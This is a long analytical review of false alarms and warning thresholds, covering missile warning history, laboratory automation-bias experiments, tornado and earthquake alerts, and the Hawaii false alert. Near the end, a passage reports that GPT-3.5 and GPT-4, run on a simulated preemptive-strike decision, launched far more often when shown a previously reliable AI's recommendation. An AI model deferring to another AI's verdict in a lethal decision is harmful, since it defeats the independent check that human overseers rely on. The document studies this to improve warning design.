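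When reports of a coming attack arrived in the spring of 1973, the Israeli army raised its readiness and called up some reservists. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, had considered war unlikely, and no war came. Egypt also called up its reservists and sent them home some 20 times that year. By October, these signs had often proved harmless, and Zeira appeared to have been right to doubt them in the spring.

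Early on October 6, Israel's leaders learned from an Egyptian source that war would begin that day. It began about ten hours later, but the army's plans assumed at least 48 hours' notice for calling up the reserves. The warning came too late and counts as a miss.

A lower threshold would have helped here. If an unnecessary call-up does a hundredth of the harm of an attack on an unprepared army, a call-up is worthwhile once the probability of war exceeds about 1%, and a probability described as "low" could easily be 5%. The model of Pearl Harbor issued its early alert for the same reason. Even 20 unnecessary call-ups would do only a fifth of the harm of one surprise attack, if each did no more harm than the last. In practice, repeated call-ups would probably become harder to sustain, and an enemy who knew the threshold could hold exercises to wear the army out.

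It is uncertain how much the earlier alarms contributed to the miss. The analysts' theory of Egyptian strategy predated the spring alert and might have misled them anyway. Egyptian planners had also considered attacking in May, so the spring warning may have been wrong only about the date.

### A false intelligence report, 2026

On September 18, 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), about a case in intelligence analysis, not missile warning. The article describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

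In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command gave an AI chatbot intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

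CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistaken identification to the analyst instead of the chatbot. Both accounts can be true if the chatbot produced the error and the analyst accepted it.

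There was apparently no alert threshold to adjust. The chatbot's conclusion went into a familiar type of report that did not make clear how weak the evidence was. A confidence score might have prompted an earlier check, but only if someone had tested whether conclusions with high scores were usually right. Schuler notes that the military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

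An error like this could affect missile warning through the intelligence estimate. If NORAD still gives strategic intelligence as much weight as a sensor system, as Blair described, a false report of enemy preparations could reduce the sensor evidence needed for a high-confidence warning.

### Good judgment or a habit of disbelief

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people corrected the machine's error before anyone took an irrevocable step. Brown also argued that human safeguards would prevent a disaster. People caught every false nuclear alarm in the public record, which partly supports this view.

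None of NORAD's six threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983 led to a launch, but how reassuring that is depends on which alarms count as tests. If only those six count, the failure rate could be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. If all 999 conferences on possible threats count, the limit falls to about 0.3%, but many of those events never looked much like an attack.

The false alarms also came at a favorable time. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that they could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. Such a coincidence was quite possible, since the Soviet Union had launched four missiles from submarines in a training exercise on March 15, 1980, less than three months before the chip failed. If the chip had failed during that exercise, officers would have seen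 hundreds of false launches on their screens while their sensors were detecting real ones.

A more basic problem is that these cases cannot show whether the crews would have recognized a real attack. Neither country ever came under missile attack, so a crew that dismissed every alarm without looking at it would have had the same perfect record.

Some officials worried that crews were becoming too ready to dismiss warnings. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the "complacency" about handling them disturbed him. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored. Hart and Goldwater noted an "air of confusion" after the crews decided that the June 3 data were wrong. They asked whether the same crews could have dealt with a real attack that followed the false data.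 An enemy who could insert false data might try to do so before attacking.

Because attacks are so rare, disbelief is usually correct. It becomes dangerous when the crew's reason for dismissing an alarm would apply equally to a real attack. In 1979 and 1980, officers dismissed alarms after checking sensor data that would have looked very different if missiles had been flying. In October 1973, the signs of a real attack were just as consistent with the belief that Egypt was holding an exercise, so they gave no reason to abandon it. Petrov's reasoning falls between these cases. A warning of only five missiles was good evidence against a massive strike but not against a small one, and his distrust of the satellites would have applied to a true alarm too.

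The June 1980 record is the best available evidence on whether false alarms change a crew's behavior, but it is ambiguous. NORAD rejected the second alarm much faster than the first. Its officers may have learned to recognize the fault, or they may have become more willing to dismiss warnings.

### How the cases became public

These incidents are not a random sample. Newspapers learned of the November 1979 alarm within days, and Petrov's story came out years later because participants talked. The public did not learn of the six-second alarm of May 28, 1980 until 2012. Parts of *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a US Department of Defense memo on that summer's alarms, stayed secret until January 2025. False events continued after the repairs, according to GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, but there is no comparable public account of them. The Soviet Union apparently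 had its own accident with training data in the 1970s, but almost nothing about it is public.

The published cases probably overrepresent incidents in which a person corrected a machine. False alarms that software filters out go unreported, as do correct warnings that crews handle routinely. Governments may also keep successful warnings secret to protect their sensors and sources. Failures that kill people, such as the Patriot shootdowns and the attack of 1973, are easier to study because they lead to inquiries. Counts of published cases in which people or machines were right are therefore weak evidence of which is more reliable.

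Even basic facts can depend on who wrote the account. GAO lists a threat assessment conference on June 6, 1980, while Brown's memo mentions only the lower-level missile display conference. Brown was also reassuring the president about a system he was responsible for, and Petrov was defending a decision that investigators had tried to blame him for.

Case reports show how an alarm can go wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. They show that test data can reach a live screen and that a step taken as a precaution can result in a missile being fired. To estimate how often crews would dismiss a real attack, researchers need trials in which some alarms are true and they know which ones.

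## Laboratory experiments on people who work with imperfect alarms

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides which alarms are true, and so can count how often people reject true alarms and how often they accept false ones. None of the experiments below tested a missile warning crew. Most participants have been students or paid volunteers who watched gauges, matched faces or decided whether to salt imaginary roads.

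### Slower and fewer responses

Most warnings of a rare danger are false, so *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured how quickly people responded when different shares of the warnings were true. People took longer to respond when a smaller share was true.

Unreliable alarms also get fewer responses. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms about as often as they expected them to be true, a pattern called probability matching. Someone who expected a quarter of the alarms to be true would respond to roughly a quarter of them. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

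Probability matching is a poor strategy for a person who has no evidence besides the alarm. If 25 of 100 alarms are true, and ignoring a true alarm is ten times as bad as responding to a false one, then responding to all 100 wastes 75 responses. A person who matches would respond to 25 at random. This wastes only about 19 responses but ignores about 19 true alarms, which together is as bad as about 206 wasted responses. Matching makes more sense if people have other clues about which alarms to take seriously.

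In strategic missile warning, no alarm has ever been true, so a crew that matched its response rate to the rate of true alarms would never respond. Yet NORAD's duty officers held 255 conferences on possible threats in 1983, presumably because their procedures required it. Procedures can make a crew hold a conference, but they are less able to ensure that the crew examines the data carefully.

### Compliance and reliance

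Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means trusting that nothing is wrong when it is silent and getting on with other work. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, proposed the distinction after an experiment in which people used warnings, some of them worthless, to help them make judgments. Participants partly adjusted to how good the warnings were, but they kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. Worthless warnings were hardest to ignore when they were built into the display that participants were judging. A warning crew might find it similarly hard to disregard a machine's assessment shown on the same screen as the sensor data.

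In theory, compliance should depend only on how often alarms are true, and reliance only on how often silence is correct. A low threshold would then make people doubt the alarms but let them trust the silences completely. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, technical report 2006, journal article 2007) tested whether people behave this way.

Thirty-two students used a joystick to steer a drifting target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 30-second trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials, and they knew which kind of error to expect. One alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 harmless trials. The other never sounded falsely but missed 32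 of the 40 failures. In detection theory terms, the two alarms were equally sensitive, with a d′ of about 1.4, but had different thresholds.

| Alarm | Students' d′ | Seconds to report a failure when a true alarm sounded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 (comparable trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.37 |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 |

The students with the false-alarm-prone alarm did worst. Their d′ of 2.04 would mean errors in about 15% of trials, compared with 10% for the miss-prone alarm and 6% for no alarm, if students weighed both kinds of error equally. Those with the false-alarm-prone alarm accepted 35% of the false alarms, although they could have checked the gauge. Their slow responses suggest that they often did check it, even when the alarm was true.

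False alarms also reduced reliance. The alarm that produced them never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was silent. But they steered worse during the silences than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. Misses reduced reliance but had no measurable effect on compliance. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, reports a similar effect of false alarms in an earlier eye-tracking experiment with simulated drone flights. Frequent false alarms drew people's eyes to the instruments that the alarm monitored and away from their other tasks.

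Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms damage trust in the whole system because they are easier to notice than misses. They also point out that the false-alarm-prone alarm interrupted people far more often. It sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, while the miss-prone alarm sounded in eight, so the interruptions may have caused some of the harm.

The result doesn't support high thresholds in general, because both faulty alarms were much less sensitive than the unaided students, and Meyer and Kuchar's calculations show that such an aid helps little at any threshold. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* tested a cockpit display that warned of nearby aircraft and found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. It concluded that alarms prone to misses were the ones that harmed performance. The best threshold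 seems to depend on how good the detector is and how easily people can check it.

### False alarms and probabilities in weather decisions

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Failing to salt before a freeze brought a large penalty. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and a recommendation from a decision aid, and the share of false recommendations varied between groups. *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* reports an earlier series of experiments with the same kind of task. These ran for 120 trials, and participants received immediate feedback and were paid according to their performance.

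People made worse decisions when the share of false recommendations was very high (the cry-wolf effect), but also when it was very low. The second result probably arose because an aid can avoid nearly all false alarms only by giving no warning on doubtful nights, some of which turn out to be icy. Slightly reducing false alarms had no significant effect on compliance or decision quality. An operator who raises the threshold a little to regain a crew's trust may therefore lose detections without gaining any trust.

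Adding a probability to the forecast improved compliance and decisions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), a press release on the study, adds that people are more likely to trust warnings that include a probability. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a dissertation from the same research program, found similar benefits in several tasks, although the best way to express the uncertainty varied. When people are given a probability, they can apply their own threshold instead of having to accept or reject someone else's.

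Missile warning lacks two things that made this work. Nobody can check the stated probability of a nuclear attack against past outcomes, as forecasters can with thousands of nights. The probabilities would also be tiny. In the earlier example of a low threshold, only one alarm in 6,700 was real, so an accurate display would show about 0.015%. LeClerc notes that people sometimes treat a probability near zero as no risk at all, and tend to underestimate rare events they learn about from experience. A crew might dismiss every alarm marked 0.015%, even though a minor precaution would be justified. The display could show how much the reading had raised the probability, but the weather experiments did not test that.

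### AI advice on identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

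Overall, people changed their answers 23% of the time. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Telling participants that the AI had been extensively tested raised switching by only about two percentage points.

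Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because it is sensible to change a wrong answer after good advice. Participants also found the task very hard. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they got 2.65 right on average, when guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%. The advice was wrong in only about half of those trials, and when it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjustment for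 AI background, practice scores, age and sex. Cadets also paid more attention to how well the AI or analyst had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had been thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

The cadets had scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the civilians. Adjusting for practice scores makes it less likely that skill explains the whole difference, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of AI training from other differences between the groups. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed it. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

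Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that distrust was more common than automation bias. That figure is probably misleading. The cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so it seems to include rounds where correct advice matched the cadet's own answer, and keeping that answer doesn't show distrust of the AI.

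Distrust of automation can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a systematic review found that people more often rely on AI too little than too much. The aircraft experiment also left out a form of automation bias that matters for warning systems, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

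### Checking a machine in a hurry

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 people saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether both pictures showed the same person. Participants answered once alone and again after seeing the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time.

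The advice raised average accuracy from 65% to 79%, with the largest gain under the most time pressure. But the system alone would have scored 92%, so giving people the final say lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points. When the system was wrong, people's accuracy was 31% below its unaided level in the ten-second condition and about 45% below it in the two faster ones. This difference between conditions was not statistically significant, but with only two machine errors in each, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

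Participants were poor at telling good advice from bad. The published figures imply that when the advice contradicted them, they gave in about half the time if it was correct and about 40% of the time if it was wrong. Their prior confidence mattered more. They adopted the machine's error in 33% of the trials where they had been guessing but only 7% of those where they had felt certain. The pictures had disappeared before the advice arrived, so participants could not look again. A crew that has a machine's verdict but cannot check the sensor data would be in the same position.

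Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

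Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether the suggestions were right or wrong, although time pressure made them rely on the AI more. The difference may be partly because the pathologists had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's.

### Which remedies work

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) gives some support for asking people to judge before they see the AI's advice. One group saw the advice only if it contradicted their own answer. They kept their answer 84% of the time when it was correct and the advice was wrong, but only 41% of the time when it was wrong and the advice was correct, so they were distinguishing between good and bad advice fairly well. Overall performance was still not significantly better than when everyone saw the advice from the start.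 In missile warning, a separate first judgment would also take time that a theater crew may not have.

A general warning that the machine can err is easy to give but has a limited effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), people classified images of cells, and the AI gave wrong advice on one type. People misclassified 4% of those images without AI, 35% with AI, and 32% with AI and a warning. The warning helped more in a later phase that tested whether people had picked up the AI's bias. The error rate in that phase was 24% without the warning and 15% with it.

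Displaying the machine's confidence should help if it is well calibrated, but it could also make a confident mistake more persuasive. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (2026) found that people's accuracy was 45% when wrong advice came with low confidence and 40% when it came with high confidence. The difference was in the expected direction but could have been due to chance. Evidence is also limited on graded alarms, which sound different warnings for weak and strong signals. The paper on the cockpit experiment recommended more research on them, and the best support for them is still the weather experiment, where people used a probability well.

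Access to raw data lets people check an alarm before they ignore it, which can reduce the cry-wolf effect. But the students in the gauge experiment had that access and still accepted a third of the false alarms, while their steering suffered. Raw data are most useful when people can read them quickly. In November 1979, officers needed about a minute to see that the sensors had detected nothing, because reading an empty display is much easier than comparing a needle with a changing limit.

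In an experiment with 180 people, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that changing the rewards during the task reduced overreliance, while fixed rewards led participants to exploit the reward rules.

The remedy tested in the setting most like missile warning is practice with seeded faults, in which trainers make the machine fail on purpose. In the undergraduate thesis *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao put 113 people through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators and decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. The first four crises were practice and the fifth was the test. In the test, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but an AI estimated a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a strike.

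Without AI advice, 8.8% of participants launched. The rate was 31.4% among those whose AI had been reliable during practice and 9.1% among those who had seen it make one obvious mistake during practice. These percentages are consistent with launches by 3 of 34, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44 people, so the estimates are rough. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and Tao did not test whether advice from a human expert would have swayed them as much.

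A more serious limitation is that the final test contained only a false warning. People who had seen the AI fail may have learned to check it, or they may have stopped believing it, in which case the same training would make them miss a real attack. To tell the difference, Tao would have needed another group that saw the AI fail and then received a true warning.

Tao also ran the test on two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without AI advice, neither launched in any of ten runs. With advice from a previously reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are now long out of date, and newer ones may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to show a second AI the verdict of the one it is supposed to check.

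### What carries over to missile warning

Laboratory alarms are far more frequent than strategic missile warnings. The false-alarm-prone system in the gauge experiment sounded about every 33 seconds, while in 1983 NORAD held conferences on possible threats about once every 34 hours. Half of the trials in that experiment contained a real failure, and students learned after each trial whether they had been right. Strategic warning crews have no real attacks to learn from. The exact percentages from these experiments therefore should not be used to calculate the best threshold.

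Warning crews also differ from the participants in ways that could make them check alarms more or less carefully. A crew that fears starting a nuclear war has much more reason to check than a participant who risks a small bonus. But the crew would be under much more stress, and after years of correct output it might trust its machine far more than a volunteer does after four practice rounds. Crews also work in teams, follow written procedures, and can telephone a sensor site, while nearly all of these experiments tested people alone.

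The results probably apply better to theater warning during a war, when crews may handle hundreds of real launches a day and soon learn which alarms were true. A delay as small as the 1.3 seconds that false alarms added in the gauge experiment would still matter little there. The drop in accuracy and people's tendency to defer to a machine when rushed and unsure are bigger concerns.

Experiments on real crews could use simulated attacks. If a center with 255 false alarms a year added one simulated attack a week, about one alarm in six would call for a full response, and trainers could measure misses as well as false alarms. But a crew that recognized all 50 simulated attacks in a test might still miss up to about 6% of them in the long run, at the 95% confidence level. Crews who know that an attack is simulated may also behave differently in a real one, but hiding the drill from them may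 set off the kind of precautions that followed the test data of 1979.

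## Field studies of warnings to the public

Civilian warning services can learn how people respond from real warnings rather than simulated attacks. They issue thousands of warnings a year and can compare each one with what happened. The US National Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to its director (Graham 2026). Most tornado warnings are false, so they are the obvious place to look for a cry-wolf effect outside the laboratory.

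### How forecasters moved the tornado threshold

The Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* (2025) explains that local forecast offices issue a tornado warning when someone has seen a tornado or radar indicates one. Radar can show that a storm is rotating, but most rotating storms never produce a tornado. Forecasters therefore have to decide, usually within minutes, how much evidence is enough to issue a warning.

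The National Weather Service currently aims to detect at least 72% of tornadoes, give at least 13 minutes' notice, and keep the false-alarm ratio at or below 71%. At that ratio, about 2,140 of the warnings it issued in 2025 would have been false. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, found that the service had met its false-alarm goal in nine of the 12 years they examined but had met neither of the other two goals since 2011.

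The official lead time also makes the warnings look earlier than they are. Officials divide each tornado's life into one-minute segments and average the notice given for each. In December 2022, for example, forecasters near Dallas issued a warning seven minutes after a tornado touched down. The tornado lasted 16 minutes, and its official lead time was 2.65 minutes, although the first people in its path had no warning. Bewley and colleagues calculate that since 2017 this method has added 0.85 minutes, or 12%, to the average. That implies an average of about seven minutes' notice at touchdown, compared with eight by the official measure. Both averages count a tornado with no warning as zero.

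Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, used signal detection theory to separate changes in forecasters' threshold from changes in their skill. In 1986 forecasters warned of about a quarter of tornadoes before they touched down. New radars raised d′, the measure of skill, in the early 1990s, and forecasters lowered their threshold later that decade. By 2011 they warned of 70% of tornadoes in advance. That share then fell to about 50% for 2013 to 2016, while the false-alarm ratio fell only slightly. Brooks and Correia conclude that skill had stayed about the same and the threshold had risen.

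A simplified calculation shows why the trade looks so poor. It uses a d′ of 1.2, within the range Brooks and Correia give for 2008 to 2011, and their assumption that one in ten of the storms forecasters consider will produce a tornado. The last row gives the cost ratio at which each threshold would be the best choice, calculated by applying the likelihood-ratio rule in reverse.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
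|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes warned of in advance | 70% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate among other storms | 25% | 12% |
| False-alarm ratio | 76% | 67% |
| Implied cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | 8 times | 4 times |

Out of 1,000 storms, the higher threshold avoids about 120 false alarms and misses 20 more tornadoes. False alarms fall by more than half, but the false-alarm ratio falls by only nine percentage points because correct warnings also fall. An agency that judges itself by the ratio will see only a small improvement from a large change in its threshold.

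These figures overstate the loss of protection, because most of the newly missed tornadoes were weak. Bewley and colleagues found that the service still met its lead-time goal for the most damaging tornadoes, which make up about 44 of the roughly 1,400 reported each year. The usual length of a warning also fell from 45 minutes to 30 in 2012, which would have reduced detection and lead time somewhat even without the change in threshold.

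Official attitudes to false alarms had shifted by 2012. In 2005 NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, reported that emergency managers and the media, when surveyed, considered more false alarms "tolerable" in return for better detection and longer notice. The surveys did not cover the households that have to take shelter. After a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, in May 2011, investigators called for fewer false alarms. Brooks and Correia think forecasters were responding to such calls when they raised the threshold for tornado warnings. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which had not attracted the same criticism, changed little or not at all in 2012.

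Because forecasters apply the threshold themselves, it can also shift when the workforce changes. The Miami Herald reported in 2026 that the average weather service employee had 15 years' experience, down from more than 25 a decade earlier. Alan Gerard, a retired government meteorologist, said that some recent warnings had seemed overly cautious. He also said that the service had issued no tornado watch, the earlier notice that conditions are dangerous, before a deadly tornado in Michigan that March. These are one expert's impressions, and nobody has yet shown that unnecessary warnings or missed tornadoes have become more common.

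### Do false tornado warnings cost lives?

Bewley and colleagues found that the weather service collects no data on how the public responds to its warnings, and it could meet its three goals even if everyone ignored the warnings. Outside researchers have therefore had to use casualty records and surveys.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used differences in the false-alarm ratio across the United States to predict casualties from tornadoes since 1986. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where more of the recent warnings had been false, after controlling for factors such as tornado strength. A one-standard-deviation increase in the local false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

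Simmons and Sutter's study is the strongest field evidence for a cry-wolf effect because it measures deaths and injuries instead of what people say they would do. Simmons later said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that reducing false alarms had merit. But the study found that the harm from more false alarms was about as large as the benefit from longer notice. Trading one for the other would therefore not be expected to save lives, and the study does not show that forecasters should raise their threshold.

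Survey results are less consistent. Ripberger and colleagues (2015) asked people in a large regional survey how they would respond to a hypothetical tornado warning. People who thought warnings were inaccurate trusted the weather service less, and those with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. A comparison with official records showed that people's perceptions of accuracy partly reflected the errors they had experienced.

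Trainor and colleagues (2015) found no relationship between a county's actual false-alarm ratio and the ratio its residents perceived. People also disagreed about what counts as a false alarm. Yet residents of counties with higher actual ratios were less likely to have taken protective action.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, also found that perceived and actual false alarm ratios were unrelated among residents of the southeastern United States. But in their surveys, neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter. People who thought more of the warnings were false were more likely to take shelter.

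That last result probably doesn't mean that false alarms make people more careful, because people who follow the weather closely may both notice more false alarms and take shelter sooner. A survey at one point in time cannot separate these two explanations. The result does show that it is risky to infer people's behavior from their complaints about false alarms.

The studies differ partly because they measure different things. People who intend to shelter may look out of the window first, so a study of stated intentions can miss an effect that appears in casualty counts. People also don't classify warnings the way the weather service does. If a storm destroys a barn ten miles away after a warning, the service counts the warning as correct, but a family that saw only rain may remember it as false. A warning is officially a false alarm if the storm brings down trees without producing a tornado,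 though people who sheltered may be glad they did.

Chance is another likely reason. Suppose a county has had ten warnings, and in the long run 75% of its warnings are false. Its observed false alarm ratio would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so two counties with equally good forecasters could easily show ratios of 60% and 90%. Comparing these ratios with survey answers would make a real effect look smaller, or hide it. Simmons and Sutter used nearly two decades of tornado data from the whole country, which reduces this problem. But places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect casualties, and a regression can adjust only for differences that someone has measured.

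A modest cry-wolf effect seems likely, but the evidence is too mixed for a precise estimate. It gives no sign that people stop responding altogether, even when about three-quarters of warnings are false.

False alarms also waste time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* (Sutter and Erickson, 2010) estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year, or about $11.50 an hour. The true cost was presumably lower, since people who ignored a warning lost no time.

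People who were never in danger accounted for much of this time, because each warning covered at least a whole county. In October 2007 the service began drawing smaller areas around a storm's likely path. Brooks and Correia found no noticeable change in detection or lead time after the switch. Each false alarm now affected fewer people, and forecasters did not miss more tornadoes as a result, which made the smaller areas a better trade-off than the higher threshold of 2012.

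### When an earthquake alert is worth acting on

Earthquake early warning leaves no time for human review. Sensors near the epicenter detect the first waves, software estimates the earthquake's location and size, and an alert goes out seconds before strong shaking reaches places farther away. Operators have to choose the alert threshold in advance, usually as a level of predicted shaking.

Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019), in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, asked how well an ideal system would do if it knew each earthquake's size and location as soon as the shaking began at the source. Even this system would make many mistakes, because the actual shaking at a given spot often differs from the prediction by a factor of two. The researchers got similar results whether they simulated 10 million earthquakes spread at random across California or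 480,000 years of earthquakes affecting any of four cities there.

If a user suffers damage when ground acceleration exceeds 20% of gravity, an alert sent when the predicted shaking exceeds that level would catch only 28% of damaging earthquakes. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so most damaging shaking comes from earthquakes that shake the user's location harder than predicted, and an alert set at the damage level misses all of these.

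Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on r, the damage that a timely alert would prevent divided by the cost of acting on it. Rearranged, the formula that Minson and colleagues use for the share of preventable losses saved is:

**saving = share of damaging earthquakes caught × [1 − 1/(r × share of alerts that are true)]**

The table applies this formula to four of their thresholds and three values of r. The 84% in the last row is calculated backward from their published saving of 80%.

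| Predicted shaking that triggers an alert | Chance of damage at that level | Damaging earthquakes caught | False-alarm ratio | Saving if r = 100 | Saving if r = 5 | Saving if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6% of gravity | 90% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 20% | 50% | 28% | 31% | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 8.2% | 10% | 73% | 70% | 71% | 24% | −49% |
| 6.4% | 5% | 84% | 79% | 80% | 4% | −116% |

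Getting under a desk takes almost no effort and can prevent a serious injury, so r might be 100 or more. Someone who would do this does best with the lowest threshold in the table, although 79% of its alerts are false. Minson and colleagues give the example of a printer who can stop the presses at a cost of $200 to avoid $1,000 of damage, which makes r equal to 5. The printer should use a threshold near the middle. For a user whose r is only 2, the lowest threshold would make total costs more than twice as high as having no alerts. Nuclear power plants may also be a poor fit for these alerts, because an emergency shutdown can cost more than $250 million.

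The formula assumes that people act on every alert, however many have been false. A cry-wolf effect would weaken the case for a low threshold, but only a very large effect would reverse it. For the user whose r is 100, the lowest threshold would save as much as the obvious one even if the user acted on only 35% of alerts at the lowest threshold and all alerts at the obvious one. None of the tornado studies suggests a drop close to that large. Minson and colleagues even speculate that false alerts could serve as drills.

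There is less evidence about earthquake alerts themselves. *How low should we go when warning for earthquakes?* (2019) notes that knowledge of how people respond to them often rests on anecdotes. It recommends alerting the public only when the benefits outweigh the risks and people are prepared for the alerts.

Low thresholds also allow earlier warnings. Minson, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of earthquake early warning*, found that users who accept alerts for weaker shaking get longer warnings on average. An earthquake takes time to grow, so a system that waits until it expects strong shaking may not send an alert until the shaking has nearly arrived. Missile warning crews also lose time when they wait for a radar to confirm what a satellite has detected.

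A real warning system can detect an event but misjudge its severity. When a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Turkey in February 2023, Google's phone-based system at first estimated a magnitude below 5. Google later told the BBC that only 469 people had received its loudest alert, which tells people to take cover, when about 10 million could have. Around half a million received a quieter notice meant for light shaking. The estimate was too low to meet the threshold for sending the loudest alert more widely.

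In December 2025, the US government's ShakeAlert system warned people in Nevada and California of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake that had not happened. A somewhat higher threshold would not have prevented that alert or the false attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979.

### Missile alerts to civilians

On January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "This is not a drill". No sensor had detected a missile. According to a Federal Communications Commission investigation, a supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill during a shift change. The drill's recorded message included the word "exercise", but also the phrase "this is not a drill". The officer who sent the alert said he had believed the attack was real.

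The software asked the officer to confirm the alert, and he did. A confirmation step doesn't stop someone who believes the alarm is real, and the two-action release of theater missile reports has the same weakness. A second person might have noticed the word "exercise", but the agency let one officer send the alert alone.

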